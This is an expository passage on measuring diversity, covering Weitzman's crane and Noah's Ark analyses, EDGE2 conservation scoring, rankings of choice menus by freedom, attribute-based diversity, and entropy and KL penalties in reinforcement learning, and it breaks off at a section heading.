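2. For all three, setting A aside gives 1 for B and C plus 0.1 for A's distance to B. Setting B aside gives the same total.
3. Setting C aside gives 0.1 for A and B plus 1 for C's distance to either. The diversity of the three kinds is therefore 1.1, whichever we set aside.

The order doesn't matter here because the two largest of the three distances are equal. If this is true of every three members of a collection, the distances form an ultrametric. Nehring and Puppe explain that adding nearest distances gives a unique answer only when the distances form an ultrametric.

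An evolutionary tree whose branch lengths measure time gives an ultrametric, because all living species are equally far from their common ancestor. Suppose species A and B split 0.1 units of time ago, and their lineage split from C's 1 unit ago. The tree has branches of 0.1 to A, 0.1 to B and 1 to C, plus a stem of 0.9 that A and B share, for a total length of 2.1. The path from the root to any one species has length 1, so the other two add 1.1.

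Branch length can also matter for practical reasons. Simpson explains that if it represents the number of mutations since the common ancestor, a set with longer branches is more likely to contain a useful trait that the ancestor lacked. A drug company could therefore want diversity in Weitzman's sense without valuing it for its own sake.

The function works less well when the distances don't fit a tree. On the road, the point at 0 adds 1 to a collection containing only the point at 1, but it adds 2 if the collection also contains the point at 3. Nehring and Puppe find it counterintuitive that something can add more to a larger collection than to a smaller one. The function also handles fine gradations poorly. A set of 1,025 shades evenly spaced along a line of length 1 scores at least 6, although the two ends alone score 1.

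In 1994 Andrew Solow and Stephen Polasky proposed a different function of the same distances. They convert the distances into similarities, arrange these in a square matrix, invert it and add up the entries of the inverse. A single kind then scores 1, A and B score 1.05, A and C score 2, and all three score 2.05. The score of 2.05 is also the highest effective number that any mixture of the three kinds can reach. If we give a single kind a score of 1 under Weitzman's function too, the other three scores become 1.1, 2 and 2.1, so on these kinds the two functions differ only in how much a near-copy adds to the score.

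### One token of each kind

Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, notes that diversity can simply be added to whatever direct benefits the members of a set provide. In the three-kinds example, the agent would maximize

10a + 9b + 8c + λV,

where V is the diversity of the kinds present and λ is the weight it gives to diversity. Replacing one A with a C lowers the linear total by 2 and raises V by 1, so it is worthwhile once λ exceeds 2. Replacing another A with a B lowers the total by 1 but raises V by only 0.1, so λ has to exceed 10.

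| Weight on diversity | Best world | Linear total | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ below 2 | 100 A | 1,000 | 0 |
| λ between 2 and 10 | 99 A, 1 C | 998 | 1 |
| λ above 10 | 98 A, 1 B, 1 C | 997 | 1.1 |

Raising λ to a million changes nothing further, because a second C adds no diversity and is still worth 2 less than an A. With a billion units of resource, the agent would make one B, one C and 999,999,998 As. Solow and Polasky's function leads to the same worlds, except that the agent makes a B only when λ exceeds 19.

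Because of the distances, C, the least valuable kind, comes in before B, whereas a sum of square roots would have favored B. But V depends only on which kinds exist, so an agent maximizing it has no reason to make a second token of any kind. This is enough to ensure that a wonderful moment happens once, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wants a world in which different kinds of life are all common.

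The agent would make more than one token if tokens could be lost. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing, and λ is 30. A first C adds 27 to expected diversity value and a second adds 2.7, while each reduces expected linear value by 1.8. A third would add only 0.27, so the agent would make two. The second token guards against losing the kind, so the agent would make fewer extra tokens if failure were less likely.

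### Fifteen species of crane

Weitzman's 1993 paper shows how to apply the function to real species, whose survival is uncertain. It covers the world's 15 wild crane species and combines three ingredients.

1. **Distances.** Carey Krajewski had joined single strands of DNA from different cranes and heated the hybrids. The worse two strands match, the lower the temperature at which they separate. Weitzman used the difference in temperature as the distance between species, estimating it from more than 1,100 of Krajewski's comparisons. The Eurasian and hooded cranes are only 0.07°C apart, while the black crowned crane and the demoiselle are 4.17°C apart.
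2. **Extinction probabilities.** After consulting crane specialists, Weitzman made a best guess at each species' chance of disappearing from the wild within 50 years. The highest was 35%, for both the whooping crane and the Siberian crane. The one wild flock of whooping cranes had only about 150 birds, but it had grown from 16 in 1941 and lived in well-protected places. There were about 2,500 Siberian cranes, but their number was falling and their migration covered more than 5,000 dangerous miles.
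3. **Expected diversity.** With 15 species, there are 32,768 possible sets of survivors. A computer calculated the diversity of each set and its probability at successive 50-year intervals, and discounted future diversity at 2.5% a year.

Weitzman then ranked the species in two ways. Marginal diversity is the gain from lowering a species' extinction probability by a small fixed amount, such as half a percentage point. Conservation potential is the gain from lowering it by a fixed proportion, which gives the same ranking as making each species completely safe. Each measure adds up to 100 across the 15 species.

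| Crane | Extinction probability | Distance to nearest relative (°C) | Marginal diversity | Conservation potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian | 35% | 1.07 | 10.3 | 24.6 |
| White-naped | 21% | 0.71 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Wattled | 23% | 1.03 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| Black crowned | 19% | 0.86 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Whooping | 35% | 0.29 | 4.5 | 10.7 |
| Grey crowned | 6% | 0.86 | 14.1 | 5.8 |
| Red-crowned | 29% | 0.24 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
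| Sandhill | 1% | 1.14 | 11.1 | 0.8 |

The Siberian crane has by far the highest conservation potential because it is both endangered and unlike other cranes. The whooping crane is just as endangered but has four close relatives, including the very secure Eurasian crane. If the whooping crane died out, most of its evolutionary history would probably survive in those relatives.

The grey crowned crane ranks first by marginal diversity, and the sandhill crane ranks second even though it is the safest of the 15 species. The grey and black crowned cranes are closely related to each other but only distantly related to every other crane, and the black is three times as likely to die out as the grey. Yet moving one percentage point of survival probability from the black to the grey would raise expected diversity, which Weitzman calls the crowned-crane paradox.

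That transfer lowers the chance that both species survive from 76.14% to 76%, and lowers the chance that both die out by the same amount, from 1.14% to 1%. If one crowned crane species is already extinct, losing the other would end a lineage about four times as far from the other cranes as the two crowned cranes are from each other. Saving at least one of the two species is therefore worth more than saving the second when the first survives.

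Weitzman uses the paradox to criticize a policy of waiting until a species is nearly extinct and then trying to save it at almost any cost. The criticism depends on what it costs to reduce each bird's risk. Cutting a 19% risk by one point is probably easier than cutting a 6% risk by one point, and if costs are proportional to the risk itself, the black crowned crane becomes the better choice to protect. For this reason, Weitzman considers conservation potential the best single guide when the costs are unknown. The near-perfect symmetry between the two birds is also partly an artifact of missing data, since Krajewski had made few measurements of the black crowned crane and Weitzman filled most of the gaps with averages.

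### Boarding the ark

*The Noah's Ark Problem* (Weitzman 1998) adds costs by giving Noah a limited budget for boarding species on an ark. Boarding stands for any conservation project, such as protecting a habitat, and it raises a species' chance of survival without guaranteeing it. Weitzman compares species to libraries that hold some of the same books. Expected diversity is then the expected number of different books that survive the flood, and Noah wants to maximize this plus the direct utility of the species.

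Noah would like a simple list to check off at the door. Weitzman derives one by treating the objective as if it were linear near the starting point:

1. Let Dᵢ be the rate at which expected diversity rises with the survival probability of species i. This is its distinctiveness. Let Uᵢ be the direct utility of having the species, for instance because people like pandas or keep goats.
2. If full protection raises the survival probability by ΔPᵢ, it adds about (Dᵢ + Uᵢ) × ΔPᵢ to the objective.
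3. If full protection costs Cᵢ, the gain per dollar is Rᵢ = (Dᵢ + Uᵢ) × ΔPᵢ / Cᵢ.
4. Noah boards the species with the highest R, then the next, until the money runs out. The last species to board may get only part of the protection it could use.

This example applies the formula to three species on the tree above, A, B and C, each with a 50% chance of survival. A fully protected species is certain to survive. A's survival always adds its own branch of 0.1 to the remaining diversity, but it adds the 0.9 stem shared with B only if B dies out. A's distinctiveness is therefore 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. The direct utilities of A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0.8, and C is the most expensive to protect.

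| Species | D | U | ΔP | Cost | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.775 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.725 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.600 |

With a budget of 2.5, Noah would follow the list by protecting A and B fully and spending the remaining 0.5 on C, for a gain of 1.575. Protecting A and C instead gains 1.675. The list leads to the worse plan because it uses B's initial distinctiveness throughout. Once A is safe, the shared stem is safe too, so B's distinctiveness falls from 0.55 to 0.1. Noah could avoid this mistake by recalculating the list after each boarding, but even that wouldn't guarantee the best plan for every budget.

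### Why Noah spends the budget unevenly

Weitzman proves that, even without the linear shortcut, the best policy gives some species as much protection as possible and the others the minimum, with at most one species in between. If species shared no ancestry, this would follow from the exchange argument, because expected diversity would be a weighted sum of survival probabilities. Shared ancestry strengthens the case for concentrating the money.

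Suppose species A and B each have a 50% chance of survival, and Noah's budget lets him add a total of 50 percentage points to those chances. Their shared stem survives if at least one of them does, and the probability of that is the sum of their survival probabilities minus the product. The budget fixes the sum, so Noah should make the product as small as possible by making the two probabilities as unequal as possible. Raising both to 75% gives the stem about a 94% chance of survival, while raising A to 100% and leaving B at 50% makes the stem's survival certain.

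Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* gives a starker example. Two species have survival probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the same amount of money would raise either probability by one percentage point. Noah should spend it on the safer species, because that protects both its unique features and the ones the two species share. The shared features will almost certainly survive in the safer species anyway, so helping the other protects little besides its own unique features.

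Maximizing an objective that rewards variety can therefore require a very uneven budget. This result depends on costs being proportional to the protection bought. If each additional point of survival probability costs more than the last, Noah may do better to spread the money.

### What the United States paid for

Economists can compare actual budgets with Noah's formula. In *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*, Metrick and Weitzman (1996) analyzed which species the US government protected and how much it spent on them. They found that what they call visceral characteristics, such as a species' physical size and whether people regard it as a higher form of life, mattered much more than scientific ones, such as how endangered and how taxonomically unique it is. An earlier version, *Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation*, also reports that animals at lower risk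 of extinction received more money than those at higher risk.

Harvard Magazine's *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1999) gives examples of conservation spending. Between 1989 and 1991, governments spent $12.6 million to help the grizzly bear recover in several western states, although the species had viable populations in Alaska and Canada. The northern spotted owl, a subspecies with nearly identical relatives in little danger, received $26.4 million over three years. The sand skink, a small Florida lizard that biologists then classed as the only member of its genus, was in real danger of extinction but received less than $10,000.

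Spending more on safer species can make sense, as the example of the 99% and 1% chances shows. But that argument applies to safe species that carry a lineage, and neither the grizzly nor the owl does. The formula can still justify the spending if the direct utility of bears and owls is high enough. Metrick and Weitzman accept this possibility, and argue that people who want to pay for charismatic animals should say so. In *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation* (1998), they conclude that the central problem in preserving biodiversity is that the objective is fuzzy.

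### Species that depend on one another

Weitzman's ranking treats each species' survival as independent of the others'. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, think this makes it better suited to stocking a zoo or gene bank than to managing a habitat, where species eat, pollinate and compete with one another. They instead let each species' survival probability depend on the others', and credit each project with its effects on every species. Conservationists have nevertheless used Weitzman's approach in the field, and in New Zealand it changed how they allocated funds.

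Suppose a predator and its prey cost the same to protect. Each percentage point added to the prey's chance of survival adds half a point to the predator's, while each point added to the predator's takes 0.2 points from the prey's. If the predator's distinctiveness and utility add up to 2 and the prey's to 1, the original formula ranks the predator first. When the formula includes the species' effects on each other, the predator's score is proportional to 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and the prey's to 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the prey ranks first. The predator's combined distinctiveness and utility would have to be more than 2.4 times the prey's for it to rank first again.

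Courtois and colleagues find that the best policy is still extreme when species interact. But they assume that the effects of one species on another are linear and that costs are proportional to protection. They note that for threatened Australian birds, reducing extinction risk further becomes more expensive as the risk approaches zero.

Shamir (2011), in *An Interior Optimal Species Preservation Policy*, finds that the best policy for a keystone species and a species that depends on it is instead to divide protection between them. As a simple illustration, suppose a plant can survive only if its pollinator does, and its chance of survival is the plant's share of the budget multiplied by the pollinator's share. Spending everything on either one gives the plant no chance, while an even split gives it a 25% chance. Dependence makes the two species complements, which favors spending on both,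 whereas shared ancestry makes species partial substitutes, which favors concentrating money on one of them.

### Evolutionary history as a priority list

Conservation groups now use phylogenetic diversity, a close relative of Weitzman's function. The phylogenetic diversity of a set of species is the total length of the branches that connect them on an evolutionary tree, usually measured in millions of years. Weitzman derives a tree from the distances between species, while phylogenetic diversity is calculated from a tree that biologists have already estimated.

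In 2007 the Zoological Society of London introduced the EDGE (Evolutionarily Distinct and Globally Endangered) metric, which divided the length of each branch equally among the living species descended from it. On the tree for the three kinds, A and B would each get 0.55 (0.1 plus half of the 0.9 stem), and C would get 1. A's share would be the same whether B was thriving or nearly extinct.

*The EDGE2 protocol* (Gumbs, Gray and colleagues, 2023) corrected this. EDGE2 gives a species the full length of its own branch, plus the length of each older branch multiplied by the probability that every other species on it dies out. Species classed as critically endangered on the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature get an extinction probability of 97%, which halves with each step towards safety, down to about 6% for species of least concern. A's distinctiveness is therefore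 0.1 + 0.97 × 0.9, or about 0.97, if B is critically endangered, and about 0.15 if B is of least concern.

The EDGE2 score is this distinctiveness multiplied by the species' own probability of extinction. It equals Noah's R when direct utility is zero, every project costs the same, and protection makes a species completely safe. The score is the expected amount of evolutionary history that saving the species would preserve.

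Gumbs and colleagues scored 6,253 mammal species. The mountain pygmy possum scored highest, at 25 million years, compared with a median of 0.2 million. The new method raised the distinctiveness of the Indian pangolin because the three other species in its genus are critically endangered. It lowered the distinctiveness of the long-beaked echidnas because they share a long branch with the secure short-beaked echidna. Madagascar gained 44 priority species, mainly because so many of its lemurs are threatened together.

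A mammal qualified as a priority if it was threatened and had at least a 95% chance of scoring above the median, allowing for uncertainty about the tree and the risks. The list had 645 species. Another 82 scored highly but weren't threatened, so they went on a watch list. These include the aardvark and the platypus. Like the sandhill crane, both are fairly safe and have no close relatives to carry on their lineage.

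The scores of the 100 highest-ranking threatened mammals add up to 719 million years, or 23% of the total for all mammals. Such sums can overstate what protecting a group would achieve. If A and B each have a 50% chance of extinction, each scores 0.275, for a sum of 0.55. Saving both preserves an expected 0.325, because each score includes the same chance of losing the shared stem. A conservation group that worked down the list without updating it could therefore spend too much on close relatives, as Noah did with A and B.

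*EDGE Lists*, a page from the Zoological Society's EDGE of Existence program, reports that researchers have scored more than 70,000 vertebrates and 340,000 plants. *Global Assessment Reveals Major Extinction Risk for Angiosperms* (University of Cape Town, 2026) describes a study of 335,497 flowering plants that found more than a fifth of their evolutionary history at risk. The scores can identify the species whose loss would matter most for the evolutionary tree, but they don't determine which project to fund because they leave out costs. The next dollar might be better spent on a lower-ranking plant that a cheap seed bank could save.

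## Ranking sets of options by freedom and diversity

Weitzman's function scores a set of species that all exist. Economists who study freedom work on the related problem of ranking menus, which are sets of options from which a person will choose exactly one.

### Menus valued by their best item

An agent that knows its tastes will choose the best item on any menu, so it values the menu exactly as much as that item. In the three-kinds example, a menu with only A is worth 10, and a menu with A, B and C is also worth 10 because the agent would still choose A.

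The economist David Kreps showed in 1979 that a single condition characterizes ranking menus by their best option. The condition is that if menu S is at least as good as menu T, then adding T's options to S makes it no better.

Many people reject this condition because they think a person with one option lacks something that a person with several has, even if both end up with the same thing. John Stuart Mill argued that choosing develops our faculties, and that free choices keep a society diverse. Robert Nozick held that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to a plan of their own.

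### Counting the options

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) looked for a ranking of menus by freedom alone. They proposed three axioms:

- **Indifference between no-choice situations:** any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom.
- **Simple expansion monotonicity:** a menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
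- **Strong independence:** adding the same new option to two menus never changes how they compare.

If the ranking is also transitive, these axioms force it to count options. A menu offers at least as much freedom as another exactly when it has at least as many items. The proof has three steps:

1. All one-option menus tie by the first axiom. Suppose that all menus with n options tie, and take two menus with n + 1. If they have an option in common, remove it. The remaining menus tie, and by strong independence they still tie when we put the option back.
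2. If the two menus have nothing in common, replace one option on the second with an option from the first. The resulting menu shares an option with each of the originals, so it ties with both, and they tie with each other.
3. Two options beat one by the second axiom. Adding further options to both sides preserves the comparison, so a menu always beats the same menu with one option removed. Larger menus therefore beat smaller ones.

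Pattanaik and Xu themselves considered the counting rule naive, and near-duplicate options illustrate the problem. *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Bervoets and Gravel, 2006) compares a choice between a blue car and a red car with a choice between a train and a red car. A menu with only the blue car may offer the same freedom as a menu with only the train. Strong independence then implies that adding a red car to each menu preserves the tie, even though the red car gives the train passenger a much more significant choice.

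Strong independence is separability applied to menus, so anyone who cares about similarity has to reject it.

### Dreadful options and excellent ones

The counting rule also implies that three dreadful options offer as much freedom as three excellent ones. The economist Amartya Sen objected that we can't judge freedom without considering what people want. In his example, one person is allowed only to hop home from the office on one leg, and another is allowed only to walk. Sen thought it absurd to call their effective freedom equal, so he rejected the first axiom. The second axiom looks doubtful too, because permission to hop adds little for someone who is already allowed to walk.

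A defender of counting can reply that the dreadful menu offers just as much freedom, but freedom of less value. But then we can no longer use the rule to decide which menu to give people.

If we judge options by the chooser's own known tastes, only the best option matters. Jones and Sugden proposed in 1982 that we instead consider all the preferences a reasonable person might have in the chooser's position. An option is significant if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything else on the menu. It seems natural that adding a significant option increases freedom and adding an insignificant one leaves it unchanged.

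However, these two principles conflict with the first axiom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Adding walking to a menu that has only hopping increases freedom, while adding hopping to a menu that has only walking doesn't. The menu with both is therefore better than hopping alone and equal to walking alone. This makes walking alone better than hopping alone, but the first axiom ranks them equally.

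In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu studied a rule that counts only the options that some reasonable person would choose from the menu. Suppose some people would rather hop on the left leg and others on the right. A menu with both kinds of hopping scores 2. If we add walking, everyone chooses it and the score falls to 1, so the rule implies that allowing people to walk reduces their freedom. The rule also doesn't meet Sen's objection, because three dreadful options still score 3, the same as three excellent ones, if each is someone's favorite on its menu. A second version compares two menus and excludes any option that every reasonable person would give up for something on the other menu. The dreadful menu then scores 0 and the excellent one scores 3.

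### Grouping options by similarity

In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu returned to the problem of near-duplicates with a new rule that treats any two options as either similar or dissimilar. The rule counts the fewest groups a menu can be divided into so that all the options in each group are similar to one another. *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2002) illustrates the idea with political parties. If a country has four right-wing parties and one centrist party, a new left-wing party raises the number of groups from two to three. If four of the five existing parties are instead left-wing, the number stays at two.

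The new rule keeps the axiom that single options tie but replaces the other two. Under the first replacement, adding an option to a menu whose options are all similar increases diversity only if the new option is dissimilar to at least one of them. Under the second, which replaces strong independence, adding a group of similar options to each of two menus does not reverse their order, provided that the addition increases the number of groups on the higher-ranked menu. For example, adding a red car increases the number of groups on a menu with only a train, but not on a menu with only a blue car.

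A yes-or-no judgment of similarity leaves out a lot. Bervoets and Gravel use a ranking of pairs instead. They think biologists would agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon do, but not that they differ exactly twice as much. Their rule ranks menus by the most dissimilar pair on each, and three axioms lead to it:

- Menus with two options rank in the same order as the pairs themselves.
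- Adding options never reduces diversity.
- If a menu is at least as diverse as any two of three other groups of options combined, it is at least as diverse as all three combined.

The third axiom prevents moderate differences from adding up. If walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar ways to travel, a menu with only those two options ranks equal to a menu that also includes a bicycle and a car. Using the next most dissimilar pairs to break ties would rank the longer menu higher. But one very dissimilar pair would still beat any number of moderately dissimilar options, as Bervoets and Gravel acknowledge. To weigh the number of differences against their size, we need to know how large the differences are.

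### Uncertainty about future tastes

Kreps's 1979 paper also gave a reason to want larger menus. Suppose you must choose a restaurant today and don't know whether you will want salad or steak tonight. You may prefer a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only your current favorite. In the simplest version of this model, a menu S is worth

V(S) = Σ pᵢ × (the highest value of any option in S under taste i),

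where pᵢ is the probability that you will have taste i.

Suppose an agent in the three-kinds example has a 90% chance of keeping its present tastes and a 10% chance that C will be worth 20 to it. A menu of A alone is worth 10, while a menu of A and C is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. Adding B to either menu doesn't raise its value, because the agent prefers A to B in both cases. Near-copies add little flexibility if their values rise and fall together, so this account can discount duplicates without a separate measure of similarity.

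The value of flexibility is instrumental. If the agent learned its future tastes before choosing a menu, it would again care only about the best item. Neither Nozick's argument nor Mill's claim that choosing develops our faculties depends on uncertainty.

We may not be able to tell which of these motives someone has from how they rank menus. Suppose that adding options never makes a menu worse, and that an option which improves a menu also improves every smaller menu contained in it. Later work based on Kreps's theorem shows that a person with such a ranking acts as if consulting a list of preferences. A new option improves a menu unless, for each preference on the list, the menu already has something at least as good. But the list might represent the person's possible future tastes, other people's tastes, or several reasons for liking things, and different lists can fit the same ranking.

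People's later choices provide more evidence. Ahn and Sarver connect choices between menus with choices from them, and identify when people overlook tastes they turn out to have. Someone who insists on a restaurant that serves both steak and salad but always orders salad may have misjudged their tastes, or may simply have wanted a choice.

### Attributes and their weights

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, start from the attributes of things instead of the distances between them. Each attribute has a weight that is never negative, and the diversity of a set S is

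v(S) = the sum of the weights of all attributes that at least one member of S has.

Each attribute counts only once, however many members of a set have it. For example, whales and rhinos are both mammals. If they share no other relevant attribute, the value of the pair is the sum of their separate values minus the weight of "mammal". Whales and sharks are worth the full sum if they share no relevant attribute.

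In the three-kinds example, suppose the attribute that A and B share, such as being the pleasure of hearing a particular symphony, has a weight of 0.9. A and B also have one attribute each of their own, with a weight of 0.1, and C has one with a weight of 1. Each kind alone then scores 1. Together, A and B score 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1. The table compares this with the other rules:

| Set | Best item | Number of options | Similar groups | Most dissimilar pair | Attribute weights |
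|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| A, C | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A, B, C | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.1 |

A kind's contribution to a set is the weight of the attributes that it alone has in that set. A kind therefore never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it.

We can also recover the weights from the scores. Adding A to C raises diversity by 1, but adding A to B and C raises it by only 0.1. The difference of 0.9 is the weight of what A and B share and C lacks. Similar calculations recover every other weight, so each diversity function corresponds to exactly one set of weights.

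The attribute scores match Weitzman's when his function also gives a single kind a score of 1. Nehring and Puppe prove that adding each new kind's distance from its nearest relative gives the right total exactly when the attributes form a hierarchy, meaning that if two attributes overlap, one contains the other. Biological groups such as vertebrates and mammals form a hierarchy. "Lives in the ocean" and "mammal" don't fit in the same hierarchy, because whales have both attributes, sharks have only the first, and rhinos have only the second.

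Weitzman's theory and Nehring and Puppe's can disagree outside hierarchies. Under Weitzman's function, adding the point at 0 on a road to the point at 1 increased the value by 1, but adding it to the points at 1 and 3 increased the value by 2. Nehring and Puppe's theory could reproduce this only if the points at 0 and 3 shared an attribute with a weight of −1, and it doesn't allow negative weights.

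Nehring and Puppe (2003) treat lines as another simple case. If every attribute covers an unbroken stretch of the line, the diversity of a set is the value of its first member plus the gaps between neighbors. If these gaps add up to the distance between the two ends, the points in between add nothing. A set of 1,025 evenly spaced shades then scores the same as its two end shades alone. Under Weitzman's function, the full set scores at least six times as high as that pair.

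Attributes can also represent a kind that belongs to two groups. Suppose D is the pleasure of hearing the symphony during a long walk. We can split C's weight of 1 into 0.9 for walking and 0.1 for something unique to C, which leaves all the scores in the table unchanged. D has the symphony attribute, the walking attribute and a unique attribute worth 0.1, so it scores 1.9 alone. Adding D to A raises diversity by 1, while adding A to D raises it by 0.1. An ordinary distance couldn't express this difference, because the distance from A to D must equal the distance from D to A.

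The theory also explains why differences between pairs don't always determine a set's diversity. In van Dam's example of three-letter words, the two collections have the same pairwise similarities but score 7 and 6 if each letter is an attribute with a weight of 1. In the collection that scores 6, each pair of words shares a letter that the third word lacks. Nehring and Puppe prove that, apart from a technical condition, pairwise differences reliably determine diversity only when the attributes contain no cycle of this kind.

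This generality requires many weights. With 15 species of crane, there are 32,767 possible attributes but only 210 distances, even if we count each direction separately. Restricting the attributes to a hierarchy or a line makes assigning weights manageable, but someone must still decide which attributes matter and how much, as with Blumson's weighted descriptions.

### From menus to worlds

The formula for attributes applies equally well to menus and worlds. On a menu, each attribute can represent a possible future need that any option with that attribute would meet, and its weight can represent how likely and important that need is. In a world, the weight can represent the value of having the attribute exist at all.

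Other parts of the theory don't apply to worlds. A terrible option on a menu does little harm because nobody has to choose it, but agony in a world is bad even if it makes the world more diverse. Options on a menu also don't compete for resources, while each token of C in the three-kinds example means one fewer A. An objective for worlds therefore has to include the value of what exists and the resources it uses, as well as diversity.

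Suppose an agent maximizes the linear total plus a weight times the diversity of the kinds present. If diversity is the number of kinds, the agent makes one B when the weight exceeds 1 and also one C when it exceeds 2, so it adds B, the near-copy, first. If diversity is measured by attribute weights, the agent makes the same worlds as with Weitzman's function, so it adds C first. If diversity depends only on the most dissimilar pair, the agent never makes a B.

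Giving people varied options doesn't guarantee varied outcomes either. If 100 people all value A at 10, B at 9 and C at 8, and each can choose any of the three, all 100 will choose A. Mill's hope that freedom would keep society diverse depends on people wanting different things. A 2025 paper by Ammann and coauthors applies the attribute theory to differences in people's preferences, using attributes such as ranking a particular option first.

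The number of individuals of each kind may matter in a world, even though listing steak twice doesn't improve a menu. In their handbook chapter, Nehring and Puppe suggest accounting for this by drawing k individuals at random from the world, with replacement, and calculating the average diversity of the kinds drawn across such samples. If a fraction s of individuals have an attribute, the probability that at least one individual drawn has it is 1 − (1 − s)^k.

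| World | 2 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 A, 1 B, 1 C | 1.02 | 1.70 | 2.10 |
| 50 A, 50 C | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The number of draws, k, determines how much rare kinds matter, as the order q does for Hill numbers. Nehring and Puppe complain that nobody has explained what q represents, while k has a clear meaning. With two draws and a weight of 200 on diversity, the agent in the three-kinds example makes 75 As, 25 Cs and no Bs. It no longer stops at one C, because a single C would rarely appear in the sample.

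Nehring and Puppe suggest that the draws could represent what a tourist with limited time gets to see, or which individuals survive some future process. Common kinds then matter more because the tourist is more likely to see them or because they are more likely to survive. Neither interpretation gives Schwitzgebel a reason to want an even mixture on a distant planet that nobody will visit, unless some of its inhabitants might die out.

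## Entropy terms in the objectives of learning systems

Nehring and Puppe score a world by drawing from it at random. A trained language model similarly draws each answer from a probability distribution. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, changes that distribution. The rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer or action is called a policy. The usual objective is the policy's expected reward, Σ pᵢrᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of answer i and rᵢ is its reward.

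Expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the answers, so the exchange argument applies to probability as it does to matter. Putting all the probability on one best answer is therefore always optimal, even when several answers tie for best.

### The exponential optimum

A common remedy is to add an entropy bonus. The agent then maximizes

Σ pᵢvᵢ + τH(p),

where vᵢ is the value of option i, H is Shannon entropy and τ is the weight on it, often called the temperature. We can find the best probabilities in three steps:

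1. Adding a little probability to option i changes the objective at the rate vᵢ − τ ln pᵢ − τ.
2. At the optimum these rates are equal, because otherwise moving probability from one option to another would raise the score. So vᵢ − τ ln pᵢ is the same for every option.
3. Solving for pᵢ gives pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/τ)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(vᵢ/τ) over all options and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

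Each share is therefore proportional to exp(vᵢ/τ). Every option gets some probability, since the rate in step 1 grows without limit as pᵢ approaches zero. In the three-kinds example, we can read the probabilities as shares of the 100 units:

| τ | A | B | C | Average value | Effective number (order 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | almost 0 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 9.58 | 2.30 |
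| 10 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 9.07 | 2.99 |

The temperature τ has to suit the scale of the values, and the effect of the entropy bonus depends on whether the agent adds it to average or total value. The entropy of three shares can't exceed ln 3, about 1.1, however large the world is. If an agent adds this bonus to the total value of 100 units, with τ at 1, it makes only As, because replacing one A with a B lowers the total by 1 and adds less than 0.06 of entropy. The agent's preference for a monoculture gets stronger as its resources grow.

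Entropy also ignores similarity, so B, the near-copy of A, gets more than twice C's share. If we list ten colors of A as separate options at τ = 1, their combined share is 95%, and C's share falls from 9% to 1.3%.

### Penalties for departing from a reference model

Developers of language models usually start with a model that already writes fluently and want to improve its answers without losing that fluency. They therefore penalize the new policy for departing from the original, or reference, model. The standard penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where qᵢ is the reference model's probability for answer i. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces this objective to work in control theory from the 2000s, before researchers adopted it for language models in 2019.

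*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two parts. Subtracting it is the same as adding the entropy bonus τH(p) and also adding τ ln qᵢ to the value of each answer. Putting these adjusted values into the exponential formula gives

pᵢ ∝ qᵢ exp(vᵢ/τ).

The ratio between two answers is then

pᵢ/pⱼ = (qᵢ/qⱼ) × exp((vᵢ − vⱼ)/τ).

If two answers are equally good, the exponential equals 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model at any temperature. The penalty therefore preserves the reference model's variety among equally good answers, along with any imbalance between them. An answer with zero probability in the reference model still has zero probability.

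With an even reference distribution, the penalty has the same effect as an entropy bonus. An uneven reference can correct for near-copies and extra labels. If A is split into ten colors that share its original third of the reference, the As together keep their 67%. If the reference gives A and B a quarter each and C a half, the best policy at τ = 1 has about 61% As, 22% Bs and 17% Cs. But someone has to choose the reference, just as someone has to draw the map for the Saturation View.

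### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues used the exponential formula to infer drivers' preferences from their routes, testing it on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. In their model, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Many distributions over routes fitted the drivers' observed behavior, and the researchers chose the one with the most entropy because any other would have assumed something the data didn't show. The entropy represented the observer's ignorance, so the model didn't require drivers to value variety in their routes.

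Soft actor-critic, an algorithm introduced by Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues in 2018, gives the agent its ordinary reward at each step plus a bonus for the entropy of its choice of action, weighted by a temperature. The reasons for the bonus are instrumental: it keeps the agent trying alternatives, and an agent that has learned several ways to reach a goal copes better when something blocks one of them. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary reward training as the case in which the temperature has fallen to zero.

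### Random actions, visited states and single runs

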